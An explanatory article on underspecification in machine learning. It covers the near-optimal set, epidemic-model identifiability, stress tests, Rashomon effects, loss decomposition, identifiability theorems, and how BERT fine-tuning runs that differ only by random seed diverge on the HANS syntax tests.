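# Underspecification: why equally accurate models behave differently under distribution shift

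## What does it mean for training to leave a model's behaviour undetermined?

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score alike on the standard test but behave differently on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the term this meaning. Developers normally choose a model by its test score and treat models with equal scores as interchangeable. If the procedure is underspecified, they miss differences that appear only when people use the model.

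### From data to a tested model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that rises as the model's predictions get worse. The loss is high when a classifier of skin photographs gives the correct diagnosis a low probability, or when a language model, which predicts text one piece at a time, gives a low probability to the piece that comes next.

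The pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. It includes the architecture (the form of the function), the training data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the rule for when to stop training, and validation (checking the result). Each complete execution of the pipeline is called a run and produces one model. Developers often save the weights at several points during a run, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

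Developers usually validate a model by setting aside a random part of the data before training and measuring the model's loss or accuracy on it afterwards. A good score shows that the model has learned something that carries over to new examples and has not just memorised the old ones. But a random split draws the held-out examples from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same mix of cases with the same frequencies, so the score only measures performance on that distribution.

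Some parts of a training run are arbitrary. The weights start at random values, and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so two runs that differ only in their seeds still finish with different weights. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones, and the seed is its clearest example of an arbitrary choice. Developers cannot foresee how a given seed will affect the model, and can find out only by training several models and comparing them.

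Many current systems are trained in two stages. Pretraining, the longer first stage, uses a large general dataset, which for a language model is a collection of text. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to a particular task or style of behaviour. Random seeds affect both stages, so fine-tuning the same pretrained model twice with different seeds can produce two different models.

Once a model is in use, it receives inputs that its training data did not represent. For example, a clinic might buy a new camera, or users might write in a dialect that was rare in the training text. This difference between training inputs and later inputs is called distribution shift, and a held-out test does not include it.

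### The near-optimal set

Let L(f) be the average loss of a model f on the training distribution, H the class of models that the pipeline can choose from, f₀ a reference model (usually the best one found), and ε a small margin. The near-optimal set is then

N(ε) = { f ∈ H : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε }.

The set contains every model in the class whose loss is within ε of the reference. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) define the set this way for classifiers, using the error rate on the training data as the loss L. D'Amour and colleagues apply the same idea more loosely to predictors with similar risk (expected loss) on the training distribution, and call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many such predictors.

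A large set of near-optimal models is a problem when models that agree on the training distribution behave differently elsewhere, but not when they all compute nearly the same function. The held-out test cannot then distinguish models that will behave well after a shift from those that will behave badly, because both pass. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. Often the pipeline enforces only good prediction on held-out data.

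Because several solutions fit the data, the one a run reaches depends on the learner's inductive bias, to which the architecture and optimiser contribute. If this bias is strong, every run may reach the same small part of a very large near-optimal set. The definition therefore includes only models that the pipeline "can return", since a model that fits the data well but that no run reaches does not make the pipeline's output unpredictable.

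### An epidemic with too few clues

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the definition with a model that has only two parameters and no neural network. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. While nearly everyone is susceptible, an infected person infects β others a day, and people stay infectious for D days on average. If S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, the infected share changes at the rate

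dI/dt = βSI − I/D.

At the start S is close to 1, and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, as the linearised equations in *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) show. An analyst who fits the model to counts of infected people from the first weeks can therefore estimate only the difference between β and 1/D, not β or D separately. Holding out some of the early days as a test does not help, because every pair of values with the same difference predicts those days equally well.

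The later course of the outbreak depends on a different combination, R = βD, the number of people whom one case infects in a wholly susceptible population. Dividing the equation for I by the equation for S gives

dI/dS = −1 + 1/(RS),

so the quantity I + S − (ln S)/R stays constant throughout the outbreak. It starts at about 1, because S is about 1 and I about 0. Infections peak when S has fallen to 1/R, the point at which each case infects exactly one other person. Putting S = 1/R into the constant gives the peak infected share,

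I(peak) = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R,

which is also the formula in *Dynamics of multi-stage infections on networks* (2015). With almost everyone susceptible at the outset, the peak depends on R and on nothing else, a point that *The SIR model of an epidemic* (2021) makes explicit.

Suppose the early counts grow at 0.3 a day, so that infections double about every 2.3 days. All three parameter pairs below fit.

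| Infectious period D | Infections per day β | Early growth β − 1/D | R = βD | Peak infected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.80 | 0.3 | 1.6 | about 8% |
| 5 days | 0.50 | 0.3 | 2.5 | about 23% |
| 20 days | 0.35 | 0.3 | 7 | about 58% |

In a city of a million people, the 5-day and 20-day versions differ by roughly 350,000 simultaneous infections at the peak. Even shorter infectious periods lower the predicted peak further, and in the example that D'Amour and colleagues plot, the fitted models' peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that a fitting program returns depends on where its search starts. More counts from the same weeks would make the estimate of the growth rate more precise but would not determine D. A single fact of another kind, such as how long patients remain infectious, would settle which pair is right.

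Statisticians call this problem a lack of identification, meaning that the available observations are compatible with several versions of the model. In a later comment, *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) says he came to understand the problem through an "inexact analogy" to identification in causal inference, where many causal models fit the same observed data. He read the preceding decade as evidence against the idea that greater accuracy shrinks the set of near-optimal models by leaving them less room to differ from nature. In his account, accuracy in vision and language had risen because researchers searched larger and larger classes of models, and the most accurate networks often relied on image features that people ignore or cannot see.

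### Stress tests

A developer needs a stress test to find out which near-optimal model a training run has produced. A stress test is an evaluation designed to show which rule a model follows when the ordinary test set can't distinguish between the rules. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test.

- A stratified test splits the ordinary test set into groups and scores each one. For a classifier of skin conditions, the groups were patients' estimated skin types.
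- A shifted test uses examples from another distribution. For a classifier of diabetic eye disease, these were retinal images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of a single input and compares the outputs. A model that rates the similarity of two sentences receives "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking", and then the same sentence with "a man is walking". If gender plays no part in how it reads "doctor", the two scores should match.

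The team trained several copies of a model, usually changing only the random seed, confirmed that the copies performed alike on the ordinary test set, and then ran the stress tests. D'Amour and Heller report that in one case the team trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million weights, which is small by present standards. The fifty were practically equivalent on the ordinary test images, but their scores varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of corrupted images, such as pixelated ones. The team found a similar pattern when they took a network pretrained on 300 million images and varied only the seed of the fine-tuning stage.

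The medical results are less dramatic but closer to real use. Overall accuracy of the skin classifiers was stable across seeds, but accuracy within skin types varied. The eye-disease classifiers varied more on the unfamiliar camera than the standard test suggested. Similar experiments on BERT, a language model from 2018, tested its reliance on gender stereotypes and on shortcuts in sentence structure.

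### Shared defects and differing defects

Some models fail after a shift for another reason, which D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a structural failure and distinguish from underspecification. Dermatologists often mark suspicious lesions with surgical ink, so ink and melanoma tend to occur together in archived photographs. A classifier that uses the ink as a cue has a lower held-out loss than one that ignores it, because the held-out photographs contain the same correlation. The best predictor on the training distribution is therefore the wrong one for a clinic that photographs lesions before marking them.

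Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma-recognition network on three image sets of 130 lesions each in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. Skin markings raised the network's melanoma scores for harmless moles and increased its rate of false alarms.

The two explanations predict different results from repeated training. If the conflict is structural, every run that reaches a low loss must pick up the misleading cue. If the pipeline is underspecified, solutions with and without the cue reach about the same loss, so some runs will have the defect and others won't. Fixing a structural conflict requires different data or a different objective, whereas an underspecified pipeline may already produce a good model, which the developer then has to identify.

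Testing one trained model is not enough to tell which explanation holds. Winkler and colleagues tested a single network, so their result establishes the defect but not whether a second run on the same photographs would have had it. Wide variation in behaviour among models with equal held-out scores is direct evidence of underspecification. Little variation is harder to interpret, because it fits both a structural conflict and a strong inductive bias that brings every seed to the same one of many possible solutions. To tell these apart, a developer has to vary more than the seed, for instance the architecture, and see whether a model without the defect can match the held-out loss.

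### From the Rashomon effect to underspecification

The observation is older than deep learning. In an essay on the two cultures of statistical modelling, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to an incident report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example was choosing the best five of thirty variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 possible equations, and many of them usually have an error within 1% of the lowest, but each implies that different variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour noticed only after finishing the 2020 study that Breiman had already published a small version of its main experiment.

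Breiman was concerned that if several good models explain the data differently, an analyst should not trust any one explanation. Marx and colleagues extended the question to decisions about people. They define predictive multiplicity as the existence of competing models, all nearly as accurate as the best, that assign conflicting predictions to the same cases. They measure it by ambiguity, the share of cases whose prediction could change under some competing model, and discrepancy, the largest share that could change if a developer switched to a single competing model. They tested linear classifiers, among the simplest models in use, on the COMPAS data, which concern whether defendants reoffend. A competing model only 1% less accurate than the best disagreed with it on over 17% of individuals, and the choice of model affected the prediction for 44%.

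Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree on the data where developers measure it. Two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues state this as a bound of 2R₀ + ε on discrepancy, where R₀ is the baseline model's error rate and ε is how far a competitor's error rate may exceed it. If R₀ is 5% and ε is 1%, no competitor can disagree with the baseline on more than 11% of cases. The bound covers only the distribution on which the errors were counted. The models could still disagree on all cases that are absent from that distribution or so rare that they hardly affect the average.

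D'Amour and colleagues asked how equally accurate models differ on properties that the held-out test does not measure. D'Amour treats their study as a measurement of Rashomon effects under a new name. The terminology is still unsettled. "Rashomon set", "ε-level set" and "set of good models" all refer to the set of near-optimal models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, keeps Breiman's broad sense of "Rashomon effect", the existence of many different but equally good models. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, define the effect by the models' conflicting predictions, including those of fine-tuned large language models. Marx and colleagues had earlier distinguished the existence of many good models from conflict between their predictions, because models can rely on different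 variables and still give every case the same answer.

Ganesh and colleagues use "multiplicity" as the general term and count differences in robustness to unfamiliar data as one form of it. D'Amour and colleagues use "underspecification" for much of what that term includes, but they apply it to the pipeline rather than to a pair of models.

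## Why can a low held-out loss hide large disagreements on rare or new prompts?

A language model's held-out loss is an average over many pieces of text, so common text counts for more than rare text. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss and still respond very differently to a prompt that hardly ever occurs in the data.

### The loss as a weighted average

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a context c (the tokens so far), it assigns a probability q(y|c) to every token y in its vocabulary. If y is the token that actually follows, the loss at that position is −ln q(y|c) nats. The loss is 0 if the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 nats if it gives that token a probability of 1/2.

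Let P(c) be the probability of context c in the training distribution and p(y|c) the true probability that y comes next. The expected loss is

L(q) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_y p(y|c) [−ln q(y|c)].

Since −ln q equals −ln p + ln(p/q), the inner sum splits into two parts:

L(q) = Σ_c P(c) [ H(c) + KL(c) ].

H(c) is the entropy of the true distribution after c, the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. KL(c) is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. It is the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities, and it is zero only when those probabilities are exactly right. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) split the loss in the same way in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models on artificial text from generators they had chosen, so they could calculate the entropy. Nobody knows the entropy of text that people write, so developers of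 ordinary language models can measure only the total loss.

Now take two models that give identical probabilities everywhere except on a set A of contexts, whose total probability is e. When one loss is subtracted from the other, the entropy cancels, and so does every context outside A:

L(q₁) − L(q₂) = Σ_(c in A) P(c) [ KL₁(c) − KL₂(c) ].

The difference is at most e × G, where G is the largest gap between the two KL terms on any context in A.

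### A worked example

Suppose A makes up one context in 100 million, so e = 10⁻⁸, and the gap G is 10 nats. A gap this large arises, for example, when only one continuation is correct, the first model is nearly certain of it, and the second gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The two losses still differ by at most 10⁻⁷ nats. Liu and colleagues treat two models as having almost the same loss when the losses are 3.204 and 3.206, a difference 20,000 times as large.

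A held-out test of 10 million independently drawn contexts includes at least one member of A with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − exp(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

In the other 90.5% of cases, the two models get exactly the same test score. If the test includes one member of A, the average loss changes by about a millionth of a nat, which would be hard to notice among the small differences between separately trained models on ordinary text. A developer would need about 300 million independent contexts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one member of A. Real test sets consist of whole documents, so their contexts are not independent. If the members of A cluster in a few unusual documents, the chance of including one is lower than it would be with the same number of independent contexts.

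Training sets are much larger than test sets. A corpus of a trillion tokens would contain about 10,000 members of A, so training could teach the model how to handle them even though the test can't measure whether it did. With e = 10⁻¹⁴, a corpus of that size would probably contain none.

A low loss does rule out frequent large errors. If a model's loss exceeds the entropy by δ, the contexts on which its KL term is at least t have a total probability of at most δ/t. With δ = 0.01 nats, the KL term can reach 10 nats on no more than 0.1% of contexts. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) contains a related guarantee, which limits how well a test can tell a model's text from text drawn from the training distribution. Such guarantees are useful for ordinary text, but 0.1% is 100,000 times the probability of the set A in the example, so they still allow large errors on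 rare prompts.

### Prompts outside the training distribution

If e = 0, the two losses are equal however much the models disagree on A. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) defines two predictors as the same if they differ only on inputs with probability zero.

There may also be no correct answer for the loss to measure. The true probability p(y|c) is the probability of c followed by y, divided by the probability of c, which is zero divided by zero if c never occurs. For example, a prompt might contain the output of a software tool that did not exist when the developers collected the training text. People may have firm views about what a model should do with it, but those views come from what they want the model to do and are not contained in the distribution of past text.

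A language model produces a continuation even for a prompt that has zero probability under its training distribution. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) point out in *All or None* that the standard output layer gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, whereas some sequences have zero probability in the text of the internet. It is hard to say which prompts these are, because the training distribution is an idealisation and developers only have a finite sample from it. The distinction hardly matters for a held-out test, since a prompt with probability 10⁻¹⁴ is almost as unlikely to appear in the test set as one with probability zero.

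In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad consider the largest group of models in a class that all have low training and validation loss but nearly always disagree with one another on shifted data. They define the degree of underspecification as the share of the model class, by volume, that this group takes up. They conclude that a developer can choose among such models only by adding outside assumptions.

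### Shared weights limit the variation

The calculation above lets a model's output on each context vary separately, as if the model were a table with one row per context. But a neural network computes all its outputs with the same weights, so a training step on one context also changes the outputs on others. Almost every long context is new, yet language models continue most of them sensibly. A model that has learned to translate French from millions of examples will very probably translate a French sentence that nobody has written before.

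Weight sharing across prompts is a strong objection to any claim that behaviour on new prompts is arbitrary. The held-out loss only limits how much two models can differ, and trained models may differ much less. But sharing weights does not by itself determine how a model extends what it has learned. That depends on inductive bias, so how much two runs differ in practice has to be measured.

Teney and colleagues show that the solutions that fit the training data can be much more varied than those that training finds. They used images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a vehicle, a garment and a house number. In the training images, each tile was enough to predict the label, so at least four rules fitted the data equally well. A small two-layer network, trained in the ordinary way, learned to use only a few pixels of the digit tile. It scored about 99% when the digit determined the label,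 and about 50%, which is chance, when any other tile did. Training several models with a penalty that forced them to rely on different features produced accurate models for the other tiles too.

Liu and colleagues also found that language models with nearly the same loss can differ in how useful they are, though it took adversarial training to produce the worse model. They trained transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in missing tokens in artificial text, where the lowest possible loss was 3.196. Ordinary training reached 3.204, and a procedure designed to make the model worse at later tasks reached 3.206. When they used the models' internal representations to classify parts of a sentence's structure, accuracy was 89.9% for the ordinary model and 83.1% for the other. Liu and colleagues attribute the better result to the noise in ordinary training, which tends to move weights towards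 flat regions where small changes to them barely affect the loss. Their tests stayed on the training distribution, so they do not measure behaviour after a shift.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives another reason why ordinary training may do better than the loss suggests. It measures coverage, the probability that a pretrained model assigns to high-quality responses. According to its analysis, next-token training implicitly improves coverage, and coverage generalises faster than the loss.

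### A network that can be analysed exactly

A theorem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* shows that models that share weights can still disagree. It concerns a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the second set of weights.

Each input x is a list of d numbers, which form a vector of length √d pointing in a random direction. The correct output is β₀·x, where β₀ is a fixed vector, so the true rule is a straight-line relationship. The model's output is

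f(x) = θ · σ(Wx).

W contains N rows of random first-layer weights, which stay fixed. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and θ holds the weights that training adjusts to fit n examples. If N is larger than n, many choices of θ fit every example perfectly. Training returns the smallest of them, which is also the one that gradient descent reaches if θ starts at zero. W is the only arbitrary choice and acts as the random seed.

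As d, n and N grow in fixed proportion, the model's average squared error on the training distribution, R, approaches a value that is the same for almost every draw of W. Two large models trained with different draws will therefore have nearly the same held-out test score.

The second result concerns how far the two models disagree. Let h₁ and h₂ be their errors, meaning each model's output minus the correct one. Their average squared disagreement is

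S = E[(h₁ − h₂)²] = 2R − 2E[h₁h₂].

If the errors are unrelated, the last term is zero and S = 2R. On average, independently drawn models can't disagree more than this, because models trained on the same examples can share some errors but have no tendency to make opposite ones. D'Amour and colleagues found that S is small when the network has far fewer hidden units than examples, and close to 2R over a wide range of larger networks.

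They describe the two prediction functions as nearly as orthogonal as they can be, but according to their appendix, the errors are nearly orthogonal, not the predictions. If both models are accurate, their predictions must be similar, since both approximate β₀·x.

The third step is a change in the inputs. Suppose that someone adds the same small vector x₀ to every input. For this purpose the trained network behaves like a linear rule with slope b = μ₁Wᵀθ, where μ₁ is a constant that depends on σ. The error after the shift is approximately

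R + [(β₀ − b)·x₀]².

A shift therefore harms a model only if it points partly along β₀ − b, the error in the model's slope.

D'Amour and colleagues choose one model, with first-layer weights W₀, and point the shift x₀ along its slope error, after removing the part parallel to β₀. The correct outputs then stay the same, because β₀·x₀ = 0. Removing that part also limits the shift's effect on the other models, since all of them tend to get the slope along β₀ wrong in a similar way. The remaining error is mostly specific to W₀.

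With 80-dimensional inputs, the shift roughly tripled the chosen model's average squared error but barely raised the error of models with independently drawn weights. Simulations averaged over 50 draws matched the formula.

The result shows that equal held-out scores don't guarantee equal performance after every small shift. Each model is weak against shifts in its own particular direction, which depends on an arbitrary choice made before training. As with the epidemic curves, the data used for fitting and testing don't reveal this difference.

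The theorem does not show that such shifts are common. D'Amour and colleagues calculated x₀ from the trained model, whereas a new camera or a new group of users has no connection to W₀. A shift of the same size in a random direction would add an error that is, on average, on the order of 1/d as large, or roughly one-eightieth with 80-dimensional inputs. That error would be about the same on average for every model. The theorem also assumes a linear target and untrained first-layer weights, so it can't be used to estimate how much two language models differ. Evidence about naturally occurring shifts has to come from stress tests.

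### When equal probabilities imply equal representations

Some theorems do show that two models must match closely on the inside. They are called identifiability theorems, and they begin with models that give the same next-token probabilities. Nearly all of them concern the last step of the network's calculation, in which

p(y|c) is proportional to exp( f(c)·g(y) ).

Here the embedding f(c) is a vector of M numbers that the network computes from the context c, and the unembedding g(y) is a vector for each token y. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has this form.

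Suppose that two such models assign the same probability to every token after every context. Then the ratio between the probabilities of a token y and a reference token y₀ is also the same in both, which gives

f(c)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(c)·[g′(y) − g′(y₀)].

Suppose we put the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for M tokens into the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second model to get L′. The equations become Lᵀf(c) = L′ᵀf′(c). If L is invertible, then f(c) = A f′(c), where the matrix A is the same for every context. The two models' context embeddings are therefore the same up to a linear transformation.

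Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state this theorem, which comes from earlier work, and its main assumption, diversity, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* Diversity requires that the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings each span all M dimensions. The unembedding condition is easy to satisfy for GPT-2, because its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is much larger than the number of dimensions.

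Marconato and colleagues proved a version that drops the diversity assumption and also covers models with different numbers of dimensions. In it, the linear relationship holds for the parts of the embeddings and unembeddings that affect the output, while the other parts can differ arbitrarily. The two models must still share a vocabulary. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the approach to earlier layers, provided the rest of the network neither collapses nor greatly stretches the distances between nearby representations.

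These theorems don't determine how models behave on new prompts, because they assume that the models agree on every context, including new ones. If the models agree only on contexts that occur in the training distribution, the same algebra shows that their embeddings match up to A on those contexts. It doesn't constrain f(c) for any other context, because the theorems allow f to be any function. Even after perfect training on unlimited data, the models could still differ on prompts that have probability zero in the training distribution, unless inductive bias made them agree.

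### Nearly equal probabilities are not enough

Separately trained models never match exactly, and even a very close match does not guarantee that their embeddings are linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose embeddings are far from any linear relationship. Both models place contexts in clusters, one for each likely next token, but they arrange the clusters in a different order. Lengthening all the unembedding vectors makes both models more confident. For each context, both then give nearly all their probability to the same token and disagree only about tokens with tiny probabilities.

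When the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a standard measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, stayed at about 0.001 or below. A corollary is that if each input has only one correct label, two models can both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different representations.

Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using embeddings of only two dimensions. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a linear similarity of 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. The experiment shows that models with nearly equal test losses can have different representations, but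 it doesn't test whether this also happens in practice when their predictions are nearly equal.

A stricter measure of closeness does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the average squared difference between the models' logits, the scores that the output layer converts into probabilities. They prove that a small logit distance implies a nearly linear relationship between the embeddings. A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small logit distance in general, but it does limit that distance if neither model ever gives a token a probability below some minimum τ. In that case

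(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then only guarantee a squared logit distance below about 230,000, which is too loose to be useful. The logit distance is also an average over the training distribution, so even a very small value would not restrict the models on contexts that almost never occur in it.

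The 2025 paper contains some evidence that larger networks agree more. The team trained 20 networks with different seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks learned more similar probabilities and representations. These three-layer networks sorted points on a plane into a few classes, so the trend is only weak evidence about language models.

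## How far did identically fine-tuned language models diverge on syntax and stereotype tests?

Bounds and theorems can't show how much two language models will differ in practice, so researchers have to train the same model many times and compare the results. The most detailed comparisons used BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its two main versions have about 110 million and 340 million weights. Much larger models have since replaced them, so these results describe an earlier generation.

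Researchers first saw large differences between training runs on artificial tasks. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes two such experiments. Weber and colleagues (2018) trained 50 copies of a network on a symbol-replacement task. All scored above 99% on ordinary test data, but on one set of unfamiliar inputs they ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. Liška and colleagues (2018) trained 5,000 small networks to look up answers in tables, and only a few learned to combine the lookups in new ways. Both teams deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training data. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether runs would differ as much after training on ordinary sentences.

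### One hundred copies of BERT

They chose natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the relation between them. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, living in a town neither implies nor rules out having a house there, so that pair is neutral. The training data came from MNLI, a collection of about 392,000 labelled pairs from several genres of English.

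Every run started from the same pretrained copy of the smaller BERT, with a new output layer that chose one of the three labels. Fine-tuning adjusted all the weights over three passes through the data. The 100 runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training pairs. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% accuracy on 9,815 held-out pairs.

The team then tested the models on HANS, a stress test that McCoy and Linzen had built with Ellie Pavlick. It targets three shortcuts, or heuristics, that a model could learn from MNLI.

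- The lexical overlap heuristic treats a premise as entailing any hypothesis made up of its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- The subsequence heuristic accepts any unbroken string of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then entail "The actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then entail "The artist slept".

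HANS contains thirty types of sentence pair, ten for each heuristic. Each heuristic gives the right answer for five of its ten types and the wrong answer for the other five. HANS has only two labels, so the team counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". A model that always follows a heuristic scores 100% on the pairs where the heuristic is right and 0% where it is wrong, whereas random guessing scores 50% on both.

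The models differed most on pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic fails. The correct answer to every pair in this table is "non-entailment".

| Type | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
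| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

Accuracy over the whole category ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The swaps are especially striking because they require only telling a subject from an object.

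A run that scored 55% was not guessing. Guessing would also have given a score of about 50% on the pairs where the words overlap and the premise does entail the hypothesis, and every run scored at least 93% on those. The best runs therefore made some use of sentence structure, though none used it reliably. The worst runs answered "entailment" almost every time the words matched.

### What stayed the same across runs

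Accuracy on several parts of HANS barely varied between runs. Every run scored at least 93% on each of the three categories where the heuristics work. Where the subsequence heuristic fails, every run scored between 1% and 14%. Where the constituent heuristic fails, average accuracy ranged from 3% to 24%, but one type of pair in that category varied much more. When the premise was a sentence such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and the hypothesis was "The senators ran", accuracy ranged from 14% to 70%.

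All the runs handled passive sentences poorly. Nearly every run predicted "entailment" both when the hypothesis correctly turned a passive sentence into an active one and when it reversed who did what to whom. Changing only the seed would not have produced a model that handled both kinds of pair correctly.

The runs also agreed closely on ordinary data. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the held-out pairs. Two models with error rates of about 16% could disagree on as many as 32% of the pairs, far more than the observed 6.9%. Every one of the 100 runs was right on the same 6,526 pairs and wrong on the same 526, together 72% of the held-out set. About a third of a typical run's errors were therefore on pairs that every run got wrong.

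Some of those 526 pairs arguably have the wrong label in the dataset. Others require counting, or knowledge such as what a nod looks like. In a few, the premise and hypothesis share many words but differ in meaning. In one, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. McCoy and colleagues take these high-overlap pairs as further evidence that the models had learned the lexical overlap heuristic.

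### Why the held-out set could not tell the runs apart

Counts by Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, help explain how the models could agree on MNLI and differ on HANS. All the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise in only 2,380 of about 392,000 MNLI training pairs. Of these, 2,139 are labeled "entailment" and 241 are not. The heuristic of predicting entailment from such overlap is thus right for about 90% of these pairs, and the 241 exceptions make up only 0.06% of the training data.

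At that rate, the held-out set would contain about six pairs that contradict the heuristic. A model that got all six right would score only 0.06 percentage points higher than one that got all six wrong, if they did equally well on the other pairs. The 100 runs already differed by up to 1.2 points for other reasons, so you could not tell from held-out accuracy which models relied on the heuristic.

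A correct reading of the sentences would get the 2,139 entailed pairs right, as the heuristic does, and would do better than the heuristic on the other 241. The variation on HANS is therefore a case of underspecification rather than a conflict between the training data and the desired behaviour. However, the training data favour the correct reading only very weakly, and the few counterexamples to the heuristic in MNLI need not resemble the sentence types in HANS.

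McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions were equally easy for training to reach, so the starting weights and the order of examples determined which one a run found. To reduce the variation, they propose using a model with a stronger inductive bias or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They point out that children who hear very different speech end up with similar grammars. Since all their runs shared BERT's pretrained weights, they expected that repeating the pretraining as well might increase the variation.

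### Template sentences exaggerate the spread

HANS's sentences come from templates, so its scores are less stable than those of a test built from varied text. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned six pretrained language models ten times each and found that accuracy was steady on MNLI but unstable on HANS and on a numerical reasoning test.

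They explain this by splitting the variance of a model's accuracy across runs into two parts. Let C_i be 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. For a test with N items,

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) [ Σ_i Var(C_i) + 2 Σ_(i<j) Cov(C_i, C_j) ].

The first sum measures how much the answers to individual items vary from run to run. The second measures how much the answers to different items vary together. If the items vary independently, the second sum is zero, and the variance shrinks as the test gets longer. If a run gets all the sentences from a template right or all of them wrong, adding more sentences from that template does not reduce the variance.

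The standard deviation of BERT's accuracy on HANS was 1.51 points across runs, compared with 0.10 if the items had varied independently. The two figures were 3.76 and 0.33 on the numerical test, and 0.24 and 0.18 on MNLI. Groups of similar HANS sentences therefore changed together, as one would expect if the runs had learned different rules, while most of the variation on MNLI was scattered over unrelated items.

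A 66-point range on one template does not measure the difference that users would notice on natural text. Zhou and colleagues tested reasoning about quantities on synthetic sentences and on sentences from real sources, and the standard deviation across runs was 3.47 points on the synthetic test and 0.66 on the natural one. Overall HANS scores also varied far less than scores on its most variable parts, because most of its categories hardly changed between runs. The best and worst of ten runs differed by about four points overall.

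Within this generation of models, larger size did not consistently increase or reduce the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues found that, after adjusting for test set size, the standard deviation on HANS was 11 times that on MNLI for the smaller BERT and 18 times for the larger one. For RoBERTa, a similar model with ten times as much pretraining data, the ratio fell from 15 in the smaller version to 10 in the larger. Using some HANS examples to choose the best checkpoint of each BERT run raised average HANS accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation stayed at about 1.5 points.

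### Changing the pretraining seed as well

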